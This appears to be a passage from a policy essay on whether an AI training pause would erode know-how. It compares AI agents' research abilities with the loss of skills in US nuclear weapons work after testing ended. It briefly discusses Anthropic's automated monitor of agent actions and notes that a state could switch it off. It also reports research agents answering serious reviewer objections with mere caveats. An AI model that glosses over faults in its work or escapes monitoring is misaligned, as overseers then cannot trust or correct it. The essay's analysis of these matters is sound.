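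### How far the public record lags behind the frontier

Feuer estimated in October 2026 that Snowball, which anyone can reproduce from public material, was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Snowball performed about as well as gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and said gave similar results to o3-mini, a small closed model from January 2025. By this rough comparison, the public got a complete recipe for a model as good as o3-mini 21 months after o3-mini came out, and o3-mini was not OpenAI's strongest model at its release. By November 2026 OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model surpasses top human intelligence in some domains.

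So developers could probably use the public record to rebuild a small reasoning model of early 2025, about two years behind the frontier. Marin's 535-billion-weight model may narrow the gap once its later training stages are complete. The lag is longer when measured by training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times as much as Marin's largest run. The fully open models are better than GPT-4 on many tests because developers have since learned to get much better performance from the same amount of compute.

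A state that left the agreement would want a model stronger than any existing one, since it would gain little by rebuilding a model it could download. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be forty times larger than the biggest run with a complete public record. Published methods would help the state plan such a run. Hall says that Marin's scaling laws predicted the error of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 per cent, though the largest of those models used only 10^23 FLOP. The scaling laws don't predict how 50,000 chips will fail. To deal with those failures, a restarted team would have whatever its own companies had kept on file and the papers from Meta and ByteDance, which describe solutions at that scale but don't include a full log of any run.

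## Existing AI models as stores of training expertise

A restarted team could use an AI model from before the pause to help read its old files, and the model would work as well after eight years as it did on the first day. So the fourth premise of the decay argument holds only if the documents have gaps that existing models cannot fill.

### Recall, private files and experiment

A model could help recover training know-how by recalling published work, searching a company's private files, or running experiments to rediscover what people have forgotten. The first requires only the model, the second also requires access to the files, and the third also requires computing power, so an agreement could allow one and block another.

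Recall needs only the weights and a small number of chips to run them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. Together they have 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is barely enough to run such a model. But models learn facts from documents, so what nobody published is mostly missing from their weights.

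To use private files, a model also needs tools for searching and running code, and permission to see the files. Those files contain more detail than they did a few years ago, because engineers now do much of their work by instructing agents, which are models that run commands and edit files by themselves, and the software can save a transcript of each session. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used such transcripts in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher investigating a problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, had gone in an unhelpful direction. A company that keeps its transcripts has a record of these wrong turns without anyone having to write them up.

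Experiments have the most requirements. The team needs spare chips and, during the pause, permission to do the research, some of which the MIRI draft would restrict. A state that has already left the agreement doesn't need permission, but it is short of time.

### How much of the engineering agents can do

The most recent test, *InfraDev* (2026), gave six agents problems in the software that trains and serves AI models. Each agent had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of two and a half hours and the use of an eight-chip server. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved the most problems, 38.9 per cent, and GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, solved the fewest, 25 per cent. On the problems about training, the agents solved between 26 and 53 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 36 problems, 19 of them about training. If so, one lucky attempt would raise an agent's training score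 by about five points.

A restarted team would have engineers work alongside an agent rather than leave it alone for an afternoon and accept whatever it produced. AI companies' published figures for agents used this way look much better, but they are self-reported.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had done what its researchers asked. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks classed as successful that would take a person four to eight hours.

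This is the most important number in OpenAI's account for a restarted team. The people who stepped in were researchers in daily practice, who could see that an agent had gone wrong and knew what to tell it. Researchers who had gone eight years without a large run might notice the problem later or not at all. With their help, an agent that succeeds half the time with expert help may do considerably worse.

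Anthropic published its own measure the same month. It rated its AI research and development on a scale, designed by the research institute Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that when Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least did large chunks under close direction, and none of the work ran without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic derived these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, which is a rough way to measure who did what. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators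 about as much access as its own staff have, so they may eventually check the figures.

Anthropic's June document contains an example much closer to a frontier training run. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and Claude tried one setting after another until it found the cause, an obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. This is one incident, which the company chose because it went well. But Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its engineers' most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with another copy of Claude judging success.

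By then Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. So at least one frontier company already uses a model for most of its code-writing and much of its debugging, and that model will not lose those skills over time.

### Judgment

It is much less clear whether models also have the engineers' judgment. Anthropic tested this with the 129 wrong turns. It showed various Claude models each session up to the moment before the researcher's mistake and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64 per cent.

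That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. An engineer who was out of practice would presumably make more mistakes and so benefit more from the models' suggestions, but would still have to tell the good ones from the bad.

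The best outside evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They chose two unpublished papers, so that no model could have read the answers, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credit for experiments on rented chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

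The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken chip environments, running hundreds of experiments and writing up the results. The only technical fault a person had to fix was a bug in the software around the model. This surprised people in the field, as nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

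The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Each agent began with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after quick tests on small or made-up datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious faults, the agents added caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, had nearly all the same problems.

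Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and stronger models have since come out. The agents' task was also a poor match for the needs of a state in a hurry, which would have to make a large training run work, mostly by known methods, rather than write original papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research, as opposed to steady improvement towards a fixed target.

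Still, the agents' weakness would hurt in a training run. Someone watching the error curve has to decide when there is enough evidence to stop the run or abandon a fix that isn't working, as Marin's engineers had to do with their loss spikes. An agent that gives up its best idea after one weak test, or answers a fundamental objection with a caveat, could make these decisions poorly even if it writes code well.

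### Finding lost methods again

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by Prime Intellect, comes close to a direct test of rediscovery. The company, which rents out chips and develops open models, used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, in as few steps as possible. The best human entry needed 2,600 steps. The AI agents received a training script that needed 3,290 and were told that a better method existed. Each agent had eight chips, up to about eight days, and no internet. Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 AI models.

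Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent, the open Chinese model Kimi K3 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 36 per cent. No agent found a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something in the literature. This is a limitation for making new discoveries, but it matters less for recovering lost methods, which somebody has already discovered.

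The models' training data included that literature, so Fable 5 may have remembered the improvements it seemed to find. A cleaner test would check whether an agent could use the results of its experiments to arrive at a method that a company had kept secret, and that therefore could not have been in any model's training data.

The experiment involved one piece of practical knowledge that people usually pick up from a colleague, although there are published accounts of it too. Training the same recipe twice, from the same random starting numbers, gives slightly different errors because the chips do not do their calculations in the same order each time. Prime Intellect deliberately left this out of the instructions. In 42 runs the agent detected the variation anyway, and several models redesigned their tests to take advantage of it.

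The models mostly had the same ideas but differed in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result or mistook their own bugs for proof that it could not work. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. The choice of which model to preserve through a pause would therefore matter a great deal for this sort of work.

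Progress here has been fast. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used an earlier version of the same contest and asked agents to reproduce 19 successive human improvements. Their measure was the share of each speed-up that the agent recovered,

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

where $t_{\text{old}}$ is the training time before the improvement, $t_{\text{new}}$ the time after it, and $t_{\text{agent}}$ the time the agent achieved. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 per cent. The best result, 46 per cent, came from an agent with the improvement spelled out in pseudocode, in plain words and in a short paper. When an agent had to build on its own earlier attempts, it recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, 20 per cent of the second and nothing of the third.

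Those agents ran on models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date. One contest measures time and the other measures steps, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the 2025 agents could not reliably follow good instructions, while the best 2026 agents achieved most of the improvement without any instructions.

Older tests of reproduction show similar results. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, and the best scored 21 per cent. In CORE-Bench, agents get the code and data and have to reproduce the published results. Anthropic says that AI systems went from about 20 per cent on it in 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later. A restarted team with its company's files would face a task more like CORE-Bench, the easier of the two, but it would have to reproduce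 a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

Rediscovery gets difficult when it requires experiments at that scale. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier attempt on the same contest, in which two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using 14,000 chip-hours, and brought the record down from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Sixteen chips could do the same work in about five weeks. Each run took roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, far below the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. An agent can learn a lot from thousands of failed runs when each takes an hour or two on one chip, but nobody can make thousands of failed runs at 10^26 FLOP each.

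An agent could probably recover a forgotten optimiser setting, because its effects show up in a small model. It would have much more trouble with knowledge that only very large runs reveal, such as how 100,000 chips fail. Even results that look solid at a small scale may not carry over to a larger one. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. Anthropic reported that the result did not transfer cleanly to its production-scale models.

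### Can a model pass on a hands-on skill?

In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported a harder test of whether models can supply tacit knowledge, a randomised biology trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use AI models.

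The models made no clear difference. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the others. But the trial was too small to rule out chance, and it used models from mid-2025. At most, this suggests that a model that can answer difficult questions about laboratory work is not necessarily good at teaching it.

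Training AI differs from laboratory work because most of it is done on a computer. In the laboratory, the model had to explain each step in words, and a novice had to carry it out by hand. In a training cluster, an agent can read the logs, change settings and restart jobs itself, so nobody has to learn the skill from it. It also gets results quickly, whereas a biologist may wait days to find out that the cells have died. People would still have to repair faults in cables, cooling and power supply on site, and make the decisions that a company would not leave to an agent on such an expensive machine.

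### Engineers who delegate

If engineers hand training work to models, they may know less themselves by the time a pause begins. Polish doctors who had used AI for only a few months found fewer growths without it than they had before they started using it.

Programmers seem vulnerable to the same effect while they are learning. In a randomised experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which people have to do when an agent fails. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. Participants who asked it to explain things did better than those who had it write all the code.

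A larger experiment, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), involved nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students studying mathematics. Those who practised with a standard chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without it, than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Neither experiment shows how fast experienced staff lose a skill, but both suggest that relying on AI could make it harder for a company to train their successors.

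The evidence from inside the AI companies is anecdotal. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third regretted the loss of small favours between colleagues, since asking Claude for help is faster and nobody owes a favour in return.

OpenAI has noticed something similar. Several of its teams used to hold regular help sessions where researchers could bring experiments that had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. Traffic also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. OpenAI describes this as removing a bottleneck, which is probably right. But people also learned at these sessions who understood which part of the system, and what a particular failure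 usually meant. The agents' transcripts may preserve the answers, but reading them won't put a new engineer in touch with the person who used to give those answers.

Delegating training work to AI models therefore moves know-how from people to weights and files, where it is less likely to be forgotten, as long as they still exist when a state wants to restart training.

### Keeping, restricting or destroying the weights

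To allow for this, the retention-rate model needs a floor, a share $F$ of the know-how that sits in code, documents and models and does not decay. After $n$ months without practice, the share that survives is

$$F + (1-F)\lambda^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $F$ is 0.7 and that the rest decays at Benkard's monthly retention rate of 0.96. Then 88 per cent of the know-how survives the first year and 71 per cent survives eight years. Without a floor, the figures are 61 and 2 per cent. Nobody has measured $F$. The formula also treats all know-how as interchangeable. If the missing 29 per cent includes knowing when to stop a failing run, the other 71 per cent may be of limited use.

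An agreement that lets existing models keep running, as the MIRI draft does, keeps the minimum level of available expertise high. The models' knowledge of chips and software would become outdated, because nobody could train replacements that had learned about new ones. The models could read the manuals, but that doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues gave two 2025 models the documentation for a programming tool that had probably appeared after their training, and both did slightly worse with it than without it. Newer models are very likely better at using documentation, and a state that kept its old chips would have little need for that ability.

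An agreement might instead let models run but forbid their use for training research, which is at least technically plausible. Raj reports that Anthropic already passes every action of the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform through an automated monitor, which blocks about one action in 47,000. Inspectors could ask for a similar monitor for forbidden research. It would reduce how much practice people and agents got during the pause, but it would do little about breakout, because a state that has expelled the inspectors can switch off the monitor and still has the weights. A state that had only rented access to another country's model would lose that access unless the provider chose to help.

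The remaining option is to destroy the strongest models' weights, which one writer proposed in September 2026, shortly before the summit between the American and Chinese presidents. The proposal borrows from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year from a bomb. The proposal would limit AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two or three years to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones. Existing models speed up work on their successors, so stronger permitted models would shorten that time. The writer's gut instinct was that governments should destroy at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, and more if someone leaked a better training method. Tighter limits on chips could provide some of the same delay.

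The reasoning fits the evidence on delegation well. If engineers have come to rely on their models, taking the models away would immediately set them back far more than it would have in 2023. This is the only one of the three options that lowers the floor.

Destroying every closed model would not greatly reduce the help available to a restarting team. The writer accepts that governments cannot recall weights that have been publicly released for download, and estimates that the best of these are only six to eight months behind the leading closed models. On the small training task, Kimi K3 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though well short of Fable 5. The team would still have an assistant about as good as Kimi K3, along with all the code that the better models had already written.

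Checking compliance would also be hard. Inspectors can count chips, which are expensive and need large buildings and a lot of electricity, but a trillion weights fit on a pocket-sized disk. A government that complied would give up its best engineering assistant without knowing whether its rival had kept a copy.

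## What the nuclear laboratories kept alive without testing

The fifth premise of the decay argument is that the work an agreement permits does not preserve the skills needed for the work it forbids. The closest precedent is American nuclear weapons design. After 1992 the designers still had money, computers and a stockpile to maintain, but they could no longer conduct nuclear test explosions, which had been central to their work for 47 years. Their predecessors had gone through a shorter halt in testing three decades earlier.

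### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while their diplomats negotiated a ban in Geneva. No treaty bound them, so any of the three could resume at will.

The American laboratories spent the next three years on related work. Los Alamos developed reactors for nuclear rockets, and both weapons laboratories improved their computer codes. From January 1960, Los Alamos also carried out about 35 secret "hydronuclear" experiments, in which explosives compressed a core containing so little fissile material that the chain reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The designers wanted to know whether a bomb would produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosives went off by accident at a single point.

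New warheads also kept entering service. Nuclear Weapons Journal (2004) recounts that Livermore tested the prototype warhead for the Polaris missile a few months before the halt, and that the Navy sent the first submarine armed with the missile to sea in 1960. The designers worried about accidents with this warhead but could not test a safer core, so they added a mechanical safety device. In the mid-1960s it turned out that the device could jam, and that many of the warheads would probably have failed. Los Alamos changed the explosive in the warhead for the Sergeant, a battlefield missile, after fatal accidents with the original. Calculations indicated that the new version would work, but when it was tested in 1963 its yield was far too low to be useful.

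These failures, together with the tritium error that older designers described to MacKenzie and Spinardi, became standard evidence that nobody could trust a stockpile without testing it. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, reviewed the record for Congress in 1987 and disagreed. He argued that the weapons that had given trouble were mostly ones that had entered service without thorough testing. He took the moratorium to show that designers could not reliably prove a new or altered weapon by calculation, and saw no reason in this to doubt that they could maintain an old one. The tritium error fits his argument less well, because it concerned how weapons behaved as they aged.

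The halt ended abruptly on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear device. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told his weapons scientists on 10 July to prepare for new tests. They exploded more than fifty other devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever set off. Three years without testing had not visibly harmed Soviet design skill, and seven weeks of secret preparation had given the Soviet Union a useful lead.

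President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. The first American atmospheric test, in the Pacific, did not come until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption, because the government first had to assemble ships, aircraft and instruments, and borrow an island from Britain. The designers had bombs ready long before then, but the organisation for testing them had lapsed.

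Three years is too short to say much about how experts lose their skill, since most of the people were still there. But the episode suggests that the support work around a forbidden activity can take longer to restore than the science itself.

### Readiness as the price of a treaty

In 1963 the three governments agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who remembered the scramble of 1961, made their support conditional on four safeguards, which Kennedy accepted. The United States would continue a vigorous programme of underground tests, maintain modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and get better at detecting other countries' tests.

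Staying ready for atmospheric tests required regular practice. The government kept a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, equipped aircraft with instruments and held rehearsals. From 1965, laboratory scientists also flew these aircraft to observe solar eclipses. The flights produced good science and exercised much the same skill, because observing an eclipse also requires getting a plane full of instruments to exactly the right place at a fixed time.

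President Clinton announced a similar list in 1995, when he decided to seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. It included the ability to resume testing and a statement that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the country could no longer be confident in an important type of weapon without testing it.

These safeguards matter to the decay argument because they were part of the political bargain. Officials who feared that a ban would erode their country's skill could ask for money to prevent the erosion instead of opposing the ban outright, and they got the money. If a government considered a training pause, its military and AI companies would probably demand the same. If it and its rivals agreed, they would preserve a good part of the skill whose loss was supposed to make the pause safer.

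### How stockpile stewardship works

Divider, the last American nuclear test before the current moratorium, took place on 23 September 1992. It was the country's 1,054th, according to *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021). Congress then imposed a nine-month halt, which Clinton later extended, and the laboratories left half-finished experiments hanging over their test holes in the Nevada desert.

At first, the nuclear laboratories seemed likely to lose their expertise. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006), which draws on six years of work as an anthropologist at Los Alamos, reports that the laboratory's workforce fell from roughly 15,600 to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. Over the four years from 1993, it hired about 115 scientists and engineers and lost more than 400.

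The laboratories recovered because they struck a deal. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, Gusterson describes a two-day meeting in May 1993. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had the laboratory directors argue for more tests against three independent physicists, including Kidder. The directors did badly, and on the second afternoon one of them volunteered that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without testing if they had the same resources as before. The result was stockpile stewardship, the programme that has maintained American warheads since.

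The programme starts with surveillance. Each year, technicians remove a small sample of each type of warhead, traditionally eleven, from service and dismantle them to look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of age. Designers then judge whether any signs of age they find would affect how the warhead explodes, using simulation codes that they check against the records of old tests.

New experiments supply data that the old records lack. In tunnels at the Nevada site, scientists run subcritical experiments, which use explosives to shock plutonium in amounts and shapes that cannot sustain a chain reaction. At Los Alamos, two powerful X-ray machines photograph mock-ups of a bomb's core as they implode. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, compresses capsules of hydrogen until they reach conditions otherwise found only in stars and nuclear explosions. If the designers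 conclude that a part has aged too much, factories replace it as part of a life extension programme.

Every year since the mid-1990s, the directors of the three laboratories have also had to report whether each type of weapon is still safe and reliable, and whether anyone needs a nuclear test to be sure. Behind this judgment is a simple ratio. Suppose that the first stage of a weapon must release at least a certain energy to set off the second. The margin $M$ is the amount by which the designers expect it to exceed that minimum, and $U$ is their uncertainty about the whole calculation. They want

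$$\frac{M}{U} > 1$$

with room to spare. If the first stage must release 7 units of energy and the codes predict 10, the margin is 3, and with an uncertainty of 1.5 the ratio is a comfortable 2. As the weapon ages, $M$ may shrink. Any change to its parts makes $U$ larger. The weak point is that people have to estimate $U$, partly by judgment. A team that believed its uncertainty was 1.5 when it was really 3 would report a ratio of 2 for a weapon that was right at the edge.

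According to Gusterson, the programme cost $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion a year by about 2015. By 2025, Congress was providing about $19 billion a year for all nuclear weapons work, including new warheads and factories.

Sims, the sociologist who argued that knowledge changes rather than simply vanishing when a practice stops, observed that the work changed as funding shifted. At Los Alamos, only one or two engineers had worked on surveillance during the years of testing, but by 2000 about 15 did. Surveillance became a specialism whose experts knew more about how a warhead ages than anyone had needed to know when the country replaced its weapons every 15 or 20 years. The permitted work kept people skilled at a different job from their predecessors', and in some respects made them better than those predecessors had been.

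### Training people who have never seen a test

During the Cold War, testing was also how new people learned the trade. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002) describes a continuous round of experiments, each taking six months to five years, with several running at once. A newcomer took a small part in one and a larger part in the next. No one understood everything about a test. Divider and its predecessors needed designers, drillers, crane operators, radiochemists and many other trades, and each test put them back in touch with one another.

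In the late 1990s, a group of Los Alamos designers set up a substitute called TITANS, a two-year classified course for newcomers that ends with a thesis, which senior designers examine. Sandia, the engineering laboratory, started a year-long programme for about a dozen junior engineers at a time. Gusterson calls this the "virtual" period of weapons science, in which a new designer might interpret a 1950s test using physics that nobody knew at the time.

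McNamara sat in on TITANS classes in 1999 and thought they were valuable partly for their stories. Older designers mixed the physics with accounts of embarrassing failures and unexpected rescues, so students learned what kinds of things go wrong. She doubted that the laboratories' archives could do as much. The laboratories had scanned drawings, filmed experts talking and built searchable databases, but a memo written for a particular test loses much of its meaning once nobody is preparing that test. She watched one retired scientist annotate data from the 1980s with knowledge he said was "all in my head," because a reader without test experience would not know what could have distorted the readings.

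Two of these efforts to preserve skill ran into trouble for reasons that would also arise in a training pause. The first reason is that realistic practice looks much like cheating. In 1998 Sandia planned to flight-test a bomb guidance system, which its managers called an exercise to keep engineers sharp. Critics accused the laboratory of evading limits on weapon design, and it cancelled the project. The second reason is that a record good enough to teach a successor could also teach a thief. In 1999 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that a complete electronic archive of weapons knowledge would be the best target a spy had ever had. The archive was never built.

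MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees thought a designer needed ten years to train fully. Anyone who had done so before Divider must have started by about 1982, probably in their late twenties, and would be over 70 in 2026. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013), a student paper for the Air War College, reported that the last people with experience of design and testing were already preparing to retire. Some younger staff worked on a test or two as beginners, and retired designers can still advise. But by now, hardly anyone working in the laboratories can have directed the design of a weapon and seen it tested.

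The specialists who measured the explosions may be even scarcer. McNamara reports that in 2000 the average age in the Los Alamos division that did this work was 49, and that one of its groups had lost most of its members to retirement over the previous four years.

The laboratories had also used tests to judge which of their people were good. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert said that his profession had no bar exam like the one for lawyers, and that nuclear tests had served that purpose. He wondered who would now certify the experts and their replacements. AI companies might face the same difficulty after a long pause. Plenty of people would know the theory of very large training runs, but their managers would have no recent run to help them judge whom to trust with the next one.

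### How long it would take to test again

American officials have repeatedly estimated how quickly they could carry out another nuclear test. For most of the 1990s and after, the target was two to three years. In 2003 Congress told the government to shorten this to 18 months, but it later cut the funding, and the target lengthened again.

The most informative estimate dates from November 2017. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, distinguished between three kinds of test:

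| Purpose of the test | Estimated time to prepare |
|---|---|
| A simple explosion, with normal procedures waived | 6 to 10 months |
| A fully instrumented test of an existing weapon | 24 to 36 months |
| A test to develop a new capability | 60 months |

A state would need well under a year to show that it could still set off a bomb, and about four times as long if it also wanted to learn something from the explosion. A new type of weapon would take five years, partly because it requires skills that people get little chance to practise under stewardship.

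Nobody had tried out these planners' estimates, and the real times might have been longer. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that favours a stronger nuclear arsenal, urged the government to restore its ability to carry out a fully instrumented test within two years, which implies it thought the ability had lapsed. Part of the problem is that the equipment has changed. Even the veterans who were trying to record how to run a test admitted to McNamara that much of the technology they had used in Nevada was becoming obsolete. But a government in an emergency would waive rules and spend money in ways that a peacetime planner cannot assume, as Kennedy's did in 1961.

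### Can anyone tell whether the skill survived?

The laboratories' claim that stewardship works deserves some suspicion. In the late 1980s, they insisted that only testing could guarantee the stockpile. Within a decade they took the opposite view, after the government offered them billions of dollars a year to manage without testing. Gusterson, who knew Livermore well in both periods, was struck by how quickly the staff formed a new consensus.

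Outside reviewers have largely agreed with the laboratories, though. In 2009 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the accumulated changes in American warheads from ageing and refurbishment. Kristensen and Oelrich, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, report that JASON found no evidence that these changes had made the warheads riskier to certify. JASON concluded that the government could extend the warheads' lives for decades with methods like those it was already using.

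Sceptics mainly worry that designers who have only ever worked with codes will trust them too much. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a code was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own excellent judgment. Designers can't check the codes by exploding weapons, but the laser at Livermore has provided a fairly good test of them. Its director had predicted that by late 2012 it would achieve ignition, meaning that the fuel would release more energy than the laser delivered to the target. According to a government report that year, the shots were producing less energy than the codes had predicted. The laser achieved ignition in December 2022, ten years later than its director had predicted.

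Some of the best-equipped designers in the world had therefore been badly wrong about a small fusion explosion that they had never produced. This supports the sceptics on new designs, but it is much weaker evidence about old warheads, where designers have adjusted the codes to match real explosions and need to judge only whether small changes matter. The laser also did what the architects of stewardship had hoped, because it showed the designers that they were wrong and gave them ten years of practice in finding out why. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, makes this case in *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025), a collection of essays by the heads of the laboratories. She writes that direct contact with difficult experimental data helps keep designers humble.

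Kidder, who had wanted to end testing, also criticised stewardship. He thought the government could keep the stockpile reliable without tests by building identical copies of old weapons as they wore out, with experienced designers judging any doubtful cases. Russia adopted something closer to this approach. Richard Garwin, an influential physicist and longtime adviser to the weapons programme, joined Kidder in criticising the American approach. They argued that refurbishment gradually moves weapons away from the tested designs, then relies on designers to declare the changes harmless. On this view, the programme creates some of the need for the expertise it exists to preserve.

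The government never really compared the two approaches fairly. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship*, when JASON reviewed the plans in the 1990s, the Department of Energy did not ask it to consider any alternative to the science-based programme, or how many scientists the laboratories needed to keep. The Study Group campaigns against nuclear weapons, but its point is reasonable. If Kidder was right, the survival of the stockpile is weak evidence that the expensive programme preserved anything essential, because the weapons might have lasted just as well without it.

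His approach depends on factories making identical parts, which they later found very hard to do with Fogbank. It would suit AI training better, because a company can copy its code and settings exactly.

### The order of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting the Chinese president, Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. The military tests missiles, but the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear test explosions, and no country except North Korea had openly carried one out since the 1990s.

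Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests under discussion would involve the other parts of a weapon, without a nuclear explosion. Vladimir Putin nevertheless told his officials to draft proposals for possible test preparations. In February 2026, an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denied. The United States had not resumed explosive testing by then.

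The president's stated reason for wanting tests was what other countries were doing, and the pressure did not come from any loss of confidence at the laboratories. In the collection that Livermore published in November 2025, Budil writes that simulation, checked against old tests and precise experiments, has proved "exceptionally effective", and that the country has sustained and modernised its weapons without further underground tests. People who design a training pause should expect something similar. A government may decide to break out of the pause because it suspects a rival, whether or not its own engineers have kept up their skills.

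### New designs

The laboratory directors are much less satisfied with their ability to produce new weapons. In the summary of the same collection, Roberts writes that the government reshaped the weapons complex for stewardship after the Cold War but did not renew it for designing, engineering and producing new weapons in quantity. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory date the newest American design to the 1980s.

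During the years of testing, designers expected to learn from failures. Buffett says that the United States used an average of six nuclear explosions to develop each new weapon model, and that France reported needing as many as 22. A designer today can calculate what a new weapon would do but cannot test it, learn that the calculation was wrong, and try again.

The laboratories have had a few chances to practise the earlier steps. In the mid-2000s, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they intended to certify without a nuclear test by building in large margins. Sims observed that designers and engineers had to relearn how to compromise with each other. For instance, a designer may want more room for the nuclear components when the engineer has to fit everything inside a missile's nose cone at an acceptable cost. Life extension programmes left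 them much less to negotiate, because earlier colleagues had settled most of these questions decades before. Both groups still knew their own jobs, but their skill at working out a new design together had faded, and they could recover it only by starting one.

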